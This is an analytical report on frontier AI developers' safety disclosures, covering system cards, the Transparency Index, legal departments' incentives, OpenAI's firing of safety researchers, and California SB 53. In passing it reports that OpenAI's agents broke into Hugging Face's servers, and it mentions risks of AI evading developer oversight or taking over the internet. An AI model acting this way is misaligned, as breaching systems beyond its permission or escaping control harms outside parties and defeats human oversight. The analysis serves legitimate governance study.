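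OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate one. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, its staff argued that it did not surpass o3, a stronger model that had its own system card. The company also launched a web page with safety test results for its models.

Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on whether the frontier in the July 2023 commitments is fixed at that date or moves as models improve. OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1 only if the frontier is fixed, since GPT-4.1 was clearly more capable than GPT-4, which the text names. OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested is less likely to bring new dangers. But safety also depends on a model's safeguards and on who uses it, and a report on o3 contains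 little information about either for GPT-4.1.

### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, carried out the most thorough check of the 2023 pledges. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, then looked for evidence in documents that the 16 signatories had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, which included promises to "advance privacy" and "protect children" without saying how.

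The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The original seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. However, the first group included some of the largest companies in the industry and may have scored well without any pledge.

The average score for public reporting was 64%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Companies were most willing to publish information that also helped sell their products.

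Some of the other averages are misleading. The commitment on labelling AI-generated content scored 92%, the highest of the eight, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. Protecting model weights scored lowest (17% in one place in the paper and 23% in another), but a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only the sixth commitment required companies to publish any. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that companies could say more without harming their security or their business.

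The companies' own accounts were not much more reliable. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding security flaws, but did not say that this included flaws in its AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave neither company credit for these claims.

The study has no baseline from before July 2023, so it cannot show how much the pledges changed company behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a progress report after six months, partly to show what they did differently because of the pledge. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its commitments, although the page does not prove that those actions were sufficient.

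### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the only one of these measures that researchers have repeated over several years. A team from Stanford, Princeton and other universities compiles it from 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Two team members score each company's flagship model, and the company can then contest the result.

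| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers prepared six |

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) appeared three months after the White House event. The ten developers it scored averaged 62% on disclosing capabilities but only 24% on risks. Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from a change of method. Companies now wrote their own reports, and on average each revealed something new on about 17 indicators. The public gained this information, but the companies disclosed it at the researchers' request and were not simply carrying out their pledges.

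The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The team made several indicators stricter and replaced many others, leaving 55 of the 100 completely new and only nine unchanged. It scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that did not write their own reports scored about half as much as those that did, partly because the researchers could use only public information about them.

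But stricter scoring does not explain all of the decline, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously made public. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years got lower marks, including OpenAI (from 49 to 35), Meta (from 60 to 31) and Mistral (from 55 to 18). Wan and colleagues compared companies' disclosures on the indicators that had not changed. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta released Llama 4 without the kind of technical report it had published for Llama 2.

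The 81-point gap between the top and bottom companies suggests that management has a lot of choice over how much to disclose. IBM scored 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, both well above their 2024 results. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged more than twice as much as those that serve both businesses and consumers. This fits the theory that sellers disclose when buyers ask, but it provides limited reassurance about frontier risks. IBM's flagship was a small model that cost about $10 million to build. The Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

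The indicator most relevant to the White House pledges is whether a company tested its model for risks before release and published the results at release. Only four of the 13 companies did: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, which the Index scored on Gemini 2.5, did not. Twelve of the 13 published capability tests.

The total scores are less useful because every indicator counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing the water used in training as for disclosing its risk tests. A company also gets the point for publishing a risk test whether the results are reassuring or alarming. The Index scores only one flagship model per company, and OpenAI's was o3, so the missing system card for GPT-4.1 did not affect its score. The Index and the study of the White House pledges are also not fully independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both and the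 study's method came from the Index.

### Did the pledges create a practice that competition then weakened?

System cards predate the pledges. Researchers proposed model cards in 2019, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House event. The pledges probably helped make system cards expected of all developers, not just some, and gave critics a text to quote when a company fell short. By 2025, a missing or late card was newsworthy. When xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a card the following month.

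Decent evidence also suggests that disclosure weakened as competition grew. Wan and colleagues link the lost disclosures to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market, and Google in effect explained the late Gemini card by saying that the product was ready before the paperwork. But other things changed at the same time. Copyright lawsuits gave developers a reason to hide their training data, and the administration that had obtained the White House pledges left office in January 2025. Many of the Index's indicators, such as energy use and the sources of training data, also cover subjects on which the companies had promised nothing. The Index is therefore better evidence of a general retreat from openness than of broken pledges. The large American developers mostly kept publishing the reports they had promised, but sometimes late, and they decided for themselves which models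 needed one.

Legislators made both practices mandatory in SB 53. In the law's findings, reproduced in the compliance-case dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), they acknowledged that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". They added that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient, and concluded that it had to become mandatory. The law requires large frontier developers to publish the kind of framework promised in Seoul. It also requires a report on each new frontier model no later than deployment, a deadline the voluntary pledges lacked. The law uses a training-compute threshold instead of a comparison with the industry frontier, so a company can no longer exempt a model just because a stronger one exists.

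The EU's code of practice also asks companies for frameworks and model reports, but they are to give these mainly to the regulator and publish much less. The code has already affected what Google publishes. Wan and colleagues note that the company added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, matching a category in the code.

Lawmakers copied less of the promise to involve outsiders. In 2023 the companies committed to external red-teaming of their major releases. SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how far they used third-party evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Neither the pledges nor SB 53 covered the measures of AI research progress that some developers began to publish voluntarily in 2026.

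## How legal departments shape what companies share

In-house lawyers at a frontier developer will normally want to read any voluntary disclosure about its models before it is published. They can ask researchers to soften a sentence, cut a result or drop the post. Outsiders rarely see this because legal advice is confidential, and no published study appears to have examined how lawyers at AI companies review safety disclosures. The law makes these lawyers' incentives fairly clear, but evidence of how lawyers act on such incentives comes mostly from other fields, so applying it to AI is an inference.

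### What counsel weighs before a statement goes out

Suppose a safety team wants to report in a blog post that the company's newest model gave novices no useful help in making a biological weapon. The company's lawyers will ask what happens if this turns out to be false. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial claims, states have similar consumer laws, and investors can sue for fraud even if the company is privately held. Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. Lawyers can therefore reduce the risk by making the post less specific, but this also makes it less useful.

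An accurate post about one test could still mislead readers if the company leaves out a second test with less reassuring results. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use a central part of the federal anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, but can sue if an omission makes a statement misleading. Under this holding, a company with no duty to disclose takes on a legal risk by mentioning only one of the tests that it would avoid by mentioning neither.

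Counsel must also consider how an opponent could use the post in court. Someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a company's own report on a danger is evidence that the company foresaw it. The opponent may also demand the drafts and emails behind the post through discovery, the exchange of documents before a trial. But written records can help a defendant too. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can significantly reduce liability. Such records presumably help most when the company behaved well, and counsel may not know whether it did when deciding to create them.

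Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection. American law also requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so counsel has reason to worry about researchers who talk freely to outsiders. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyers and their clients out of court. Work-product immunity does the same for documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare for an expected lawsuit. A company that gives a protected document to an evaluator or an agency may lose the protection, and most American courts don't let the company share the document with a regulator while withholding it from people who sue the company.

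Finally, legal departments consider the precedent a disclosure sets. A company that publishes a measurement when the result is favorable will face questions if it later stops. If other developers do the same, the practice can become customary and then mandatory, as happened with system cards and safety frameworks.

A company's lawyers can list several ways a voluntary post might hurt the company, and can often name who would sue. The benefits go largely to other people, such as officials who understand the risk better or researchers elsewhere who copy a good safeguard. The company may gain some trust by posting, but it usually can't be sued for not posting.

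### How a legal duty changes the advice

A mandate reverses this default by making it a violation not to report. Suppose a detailed safety report carries a 1% chance of a $50 million lawsuit, for an expected cost of $500,000. If the report also earns the company goodwill worth $200,000, then without a law the company is on average $300,000 better off saying nothing. Now suppose a law imposes a $1 million penalty for failing to report, the maximum per violation under SB 53, and the company thinks it has an 80% chance of being caught. Saying nothing now costs $800,000 on average, compared with $300,000 for publishing the detailed report, so the company is better off publishing.

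The company could also publish a bare report that satisfies the wording of the law, earns no goodwill, and carries a tenth of the litigation risk. That would cost $50,000 and leave it better off than either silence or the detailed report. The numbers are invented, and companies obey laws for reasons other than penalties, but the example shows how the incentives that discourage voluntary disclosure can lead a company to do the legal minimum once disclosure is compulsory. Raising the penalty for silence wouldn't help, since the bare report already avoids it. The legislature would have to specify more of the content or reduce the legal risk of detailed statements.

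Law firms began advising developers on what to disclose soon after SB 53 passed. In its guide *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen expects legal teams to work out which parts of internal protocols and test results they can "safely" withhold. It also warns that excessive redaction may make a disclosure less effective, and that misleading disclosures can now bring civil liability. A lawyer following this advice has reason to remove sensitive details, but not so many that the remaining text is misleading.

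Gray and Noveroske, writing for general counsel in January 2026, recommend that the company's top lawyer review its safety framework, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents. They also advise checking directors' and officers' insurance and deciding how to interpret terms the law leaves undefined, such as "discover", because the deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery. A company that considers an incident discovered when an engineer first sees something odd will report sooner than one that waits for a completed investigation. Their article presents outside lawyers' recommendations and doesn't document what any developer has done.

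The best-documented response by a developer is Anthropic's decision to keep two documents. Since 2023 it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages extreme risks. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it.

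The separation matters because SB 53 binds a large developer only to the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic could therefore keep its voluntary promises outside this duty, although a false statement about catastrophic risk may be illegal wherever it appears. Anthropic has not said that its lawyers proposed the arrangement or that liability was the reason for it. Whatever the reason, a company can experiment more freely in a policy that regulators won't enforce line by line, but it can also withdraw a promise from that policy more easily. Outsiders can judge the arrangement partly by whether practices that work well in the voluntary policy later move into the binding framework.

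Lawmakers can gradually raise the minimum disclosure they require. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, a 2023 essay, Graham recalls that the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 initially had no standardised reporting and left out banks and railroads. Felix Frankfurter, then an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the reporting requirement "a modest first installment". Investors found the data useful, accountants and rating agencies gained a stake in the system, and Congress strengthened it after successive crises. Disclosure rules take years or decades of revision and of resisting attempts to game them, Graham concludes, and that is a long time for frontier AI.

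### Unwritten reports after data breaches

The closest study of lawyers controlling technical information, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), concerns companies that have been hacked. It draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After a breach, a company often hires an outside lawyer, who then hires the investigators. The order matters because communications with a consultant can be privileged if the consultant is helping a lawyer give legal advice. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that outside counsel directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

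The protection is uncertain. Courts look at who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, what their report contains and who received it. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over its investigators' report on a breach, and other courts later made similar decisions. Many of the lawyers interviewed responded by putting less in writing. All 23 said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. An investigator said fewer than 5% of cases had a formal report, "because in such a report we would have to document all the screw ups".

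Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. Nearly all interviewees said that lawyers and investigators drafted these reports together, and one described the instructions as "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to describe a particular server as vulnerable. Several lawyers especially wanted to avoid written recommendations, because a company that ignored one would look negligent after the next breach. When privacy law required documentation for a regulator, one lawyer had a separate report written for that purpose. This resembles Anthropic's two documents in form, but Anthropic publishes both, whereas the lawyer wanted to keep one confidential.

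Lawyers were more willing to commission a full report if the company had good security or if the breach had harmed nobody. Written reports therefore overrepresent well-run companies, and the companies with the most to learn are the least likely to have a report. Outsiders also can't assume that a missing report means the company was at fault, because some lawyers avoid reports in every case. This is another reason silence may not expose the worst companies in the way Grossman's argument predicts.

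Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They took notes instead of recordings because early participants were uncomfortable being recorded, but they sent their findings to everyone they interviewed and made only minor changes in response. They deliberately left out companies' own general counsel, the people most likely to review an AI developer's disclosures. *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, adds data on commercial relationships and a workshop to check the results, but it also relies on 69 interviews and shares three authors with the first study, so it is not independent confirmation.

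Court rulings since then have not eased lawyers' concerns. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025), a post by a pseudonymous writer who runs a site about data breaches, summarises advice from two lawyers at Greenberg Traurig. The lawyers cite a further ruling from 2023 and suggest that companies assume privilege will not cover their communications with a forensic firm.

AI developers face the same law as other companies when they investigate an incident, so their lawyers have the same reasons to limit what investigators write, but they may not always do so. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. A breach lawyer following the usual practice would probably have advised against both steps. Frontier developers may behave differently because they depend more on the trust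 of governments and of their own researchers, or because an incident on another company's servers is hard to keep secret.

### Risk factors, forecasts and selective disclosure

Securities law offers a longer record of what happens when legislators change the legal risk of speaking. Companies that sell shares to the public must list "risk factors", things that could reduce the value of the investment. Critics complain that lawyers fill these lists with boilerplate, standard wording that could apply to almost any company. Investors learn little from a warning such as "we may be unable to retain key staff", because it is always true.

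Studies suggest that the risk factors in corporate filings are more informative than their reputation implies. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more about them, and that investors took account of the information. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared disclosures before and after 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made risk factors compulsory in annual reports. While disclosure was voluntary, the companies most likely to be sued disclosed more risks, updated the wording more often and wrote more readably. Once it became compulsory, companies with less to fear from lawsuits improved their disclosures, so the gap narrowed without all companies falling to a common minimum.

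Since 1995, a safe harbour rule has protected public companies from liability for forecasts and other "forward-looking statements" if they label them as such and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Listing specific risks therefore became a way to avoid liability. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that technology companies issued more forecasts after the change, with a larger increase among those at greater risk of being sued. Lawyers had apparently been holding some forecasts back because of the legal risk.

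Frontier developers have mostly lacked this protection. The safe harbour excludes companies that don't yet file public reports with the SEC, as well as statements made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public (its IPO). A private developer that predicts when AI will automate its research has to rely on weaker protections that judges have developed. Even for public companies, the safe harbour covers only private lawsuits under securities law. A legislature that wanted candid forecasts of AI risk could create a similar protection for them, but the evidence that this would work comes from forecasts of sales and earnings.

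Securities law also provides a test case for restricting informal channels. Companies used to brief favoured analysts before telling everyone else. Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), which took effect in October 2000, restricted this practice. A public company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information promptly.

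Many people in the securities industry predicted that companies' lawyers would respond to Regulation FD by telling executives to say less. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, found that companies made considerably more public statements about future earnings, and that investors did not seem worse informed. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found harm mainly to small companies. Analysts stopped covering some of them, and raising money became more expensive. The effect was stronger for companies with complex information to communicate. Both studies compare periods before and after the rule took effect in October 2000, when technology shares were also collapsing, so neither can fully isolate the rule's effect.

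Under Regulation FD, companies could easily move a simple figure such as an earnings forecast from a private call to a press release, but complicated information was harder to replace. The same may be true of AI, because much of what safety researchers tell evaluators is complicated. A rule that forced AI companies to publish everything they told outsiders might therefore produce more public numbers and fewer useful conversations. Regulation FD itself would not have this effect on most safety work, even at a listed company, because it doesn't restrict conversations with officials acting as regulators and it exempts anyone who has agreed to keep the information confidential. A listed company's lawyers would still have a reason to insist on a signed confidentiality agreement before researchers talked to an outsider who might own shares.

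### The Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings

Two frontier developers took steps towards an IPO in 2026. OpenAI announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC but had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Anthropic filed publicly on October 26.

A planned share offering restricts what a company can say. American law limits publicity that might stimulate demand for the shares before investors have the official prospectus, and lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". A company that isn't yet public can keep releasing ordinary factual information about its business as it did before, but this exemption doesn't cover forecasts. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders during the company's 2004 offering, Google added the interview to its prospectus to limit the legal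 damage. A blog post predicting rapid progress in AI would pose a similar legal risk, since investors could read it as a sales pitch.

There is little public sign that these rules have silenced either company on safety. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in in July, a month after announcing its draft filing. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the internet. These examples show only that lawyers did not block every statement, because people outside the companies cannot count the posts that lawyers delayed or removed.

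Anthropic also disclosed a great deal of new information in its filing. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section is 69,800 words long, about four and a half times the length of Meta's equivalent (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without human involvement. It also listed the possible reaction to its own safety views, including "political backlash", as a risk to shareholders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

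The prospectus's length fits Grossman's complaint about securities law, especially since a company is liable for a material omission from its registration statement even if the omission was unintentional. The content also reflects the law's purpose of protecting people who buy shares. Anthropic had to explain how a safety incident could damage its business. Readers learn that models may act dangerously, but not how often they did so in tests. A system card is more useful for that information, even though the prospectus is many times longer.

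Becoming a public company would also change counsel's advice, because investors can sue over some omissions in quarterly reports, which a private company would not have to file. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. According to the investors who later sued, the company's legal and policy staff had warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and executives decided not to disclose the flaw. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

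Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains another reason its lawyers might tolerate more candour than most. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. If shareholders complained about an expensive disclosure made for the public's sake, the directors who approved it could cite this duty, although the duty more clearly permits such a decision than requires it.

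### Protected reports in aviation

American aviation has combined mandatory reporting with a large voluntary system for half a century. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds.

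The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines' crews. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

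People who file reports give their names so that NASA's analysts can call with questions, and NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the reports. FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA had found no other violation by that person in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

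Each part of this arrangement addresses something that would worry a lawyer. Confidentiality makes it harder for opponents to use the report, limited immunity gives the pilot a personal reason to file it, and the exclusion of accidents and crimes stops people from using a report to escape responsibility for the worst conduct. The voluntary system can leave out the severe cases because the compulsory one covers them. Analysts can find new hazards in the voluntary reports, but they cannot reliably measure how common a hazard is because people choose what to report.

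Schwarcz and colleagues recommend a similar combination for data breaches. They would protect the confidentiality of an investigation whether or not a lawyer ran it, so companies would no longer need to organise the work around privilege. Investigators could write down their opinions and recommendations without creating evidence for a lawsuit. In return, companies would have to publicly disclose the specific forensic evidence that outsiders need.

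Such a scheme would be harder to build for frontier AI. Pilots value immunity because the FAA can suspend their licences, but an AI developer needs no licence to train a model, and a waiver of small penalties would give it little reason to report. Lawmakers would first have to create duties serious enough for companies to want relief from them. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, since a report about an unreleased frontier model could come from only a handful of companies. Protecting individual employees may be more promising, since their position is closer to a pilot's.

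### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a programme manager. The dispute over the dismissals is the most visible evidence so far of the limits of informal sharing at a frontier developer, but the two sides disagree on most of the important points.

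OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. In an October 9 statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

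Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies published on October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described the investigation as unprecedented and said that the company was developing its internal policies in real time. They wrote that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood.

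The other two gave different accounts. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three deny having leaked information about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology publication. Only Korbak says that OpenAI told him he was fired for talking to an evaluator, so all three firings should not be attributed to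 that reason.

Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be partly true. A company can have clear general rules about confidential information but no settled rule on what employees may tell an evaluator it has invited in. Without the text of the policies or the messages to METR, outsiders cannot tell whether Korbak broke a clear rule or OpenAI made one afterwards. OpenAI's refusal to give details is weak evidence either way, because employers' lawyers commonly advise saying little about a dismissal. A detailed accusation can lead to a defamation claim and becomes evidence if the employee sues.

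Nothing published shows that OpenAI's legal department made or recommended the decision. Korbak said the head of safety told him of the loss of trust. The connection with counsel's incentives is a reasonable inference, since rules on sensitive information help a company protect its trade secrets, and enforcing them shows that it takes that protection seriously. SB 53's whistleblower provisions would probably not have settled the matter, because they protect reports to the authorities and to responsible people inside the company, not routine technical conversations with an outside evaluator.

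Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the case to give outside auditors less access. Both fears could be justified even if OpenAI acted in good faith. Employees who don't know what they may share will share less than the company allows. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with external safety organisations. Written rules would give employees something to rely on, but lawyers would presumably help to draft them, and researchers who had relied on their own judgement would become somewhat more cautious, as companies are in formal reports.

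## California's SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 was the first American transparency law for frontier developers. How much it achieves depends on its wording and on what companies choose to write in the documents it requires.

### Who and what the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which sets companies' duties according to training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold therefore has only the lighter duties.

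Nearly every duty concerns "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. Read literally, this excludes an attack in which a hacker personally directs the model, however much damage results. Risks from information that is already public in much the same form don't count either, nor does a fall in a company's share price.

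### What companies must disclose

| Disclosure | Who owes it | Who receives it | What the law fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Ten topics and a yearly review | Its risk thresholds, safeguards and level of detail |
| Basic model report | All frontier developers | The public | Seven items, such as the release date and intended uses | Very little |
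| Risk summaries in the model report | Large developers | The public | Summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Which tests to run and how much to say about them |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | The state, in confidence | The subject, and a default of every three months | The contents and, within reason, the schedule |
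| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers | The state, in confidence | A deadline, usually 15 days, and four items of information | Little, once an event meets the definition |

The ten topics in the framework include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that an internal model gets around the company's oversight. The company must follow what it writes, but it only has to describe its approach to each topic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September hearing analysis, explains that the bill prescribes no standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. The word "whether" suggests that a company could comply by stating that it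 has no plans to use outside evaluators.

A company can also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't specify whether the company may act on the new version before publishing it, so a company could perhaps loosen a safeguard on the day of a release and give its reasons four weeks later.

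The basic model report closely resembles the fact sheet that Perault proposed for startups. The risk summaries from large developers are more useful. A system card that contains the required information is enough, so companies that already wrote system cards didn't need a new document. Companies have some control over when a new report is due, because each one explains in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need one. A model that only the company's staff use never needs a report, since the duty arises when a company makes a model available to a third party.

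Companies may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. But the Act doesn't assign anyone to review the redactions, and an official would probably see the missing text only during an investigation.

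The ban on false or misleading statements also applies outside the required documents. It covers anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models, including in a blog post or an interview, and anything a large developer says about its compliance with its framework. A late amendment exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This should somewhat reassure a cautious legal department, because SB 53 doesn't punish an honest and reasonable mistake in a voluntary post, although other laws still might.

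### Penalties and whistleblowers

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual sales. It is a far smaller share for the largest developers, though penalties for several violations would add up. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish the basic report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the Act has no penalty of its own if they don't.

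The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the other concessions the bill's supporters made to its opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also made companies' assessments of internal use confidential, although an earlier version would have required companies to publish them. The audits are probably the most serious loss, because without them the state has no routine way to check whether a company follows its framework.

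Employees are an important source of information about violations. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If a covered employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

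*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) responds to late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Contractors lost it, and an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for incidents isn't covered. "Illusion" is too strong, because the Act leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a company is breaking the law. But the general law doesn't help an engineer who sees a danger that isn't illegal. This gap matters more under SB 53 than under a stricter statute, because a company with a weak framework can do many dangerous things without violating it.

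### Letting companies write their own rules

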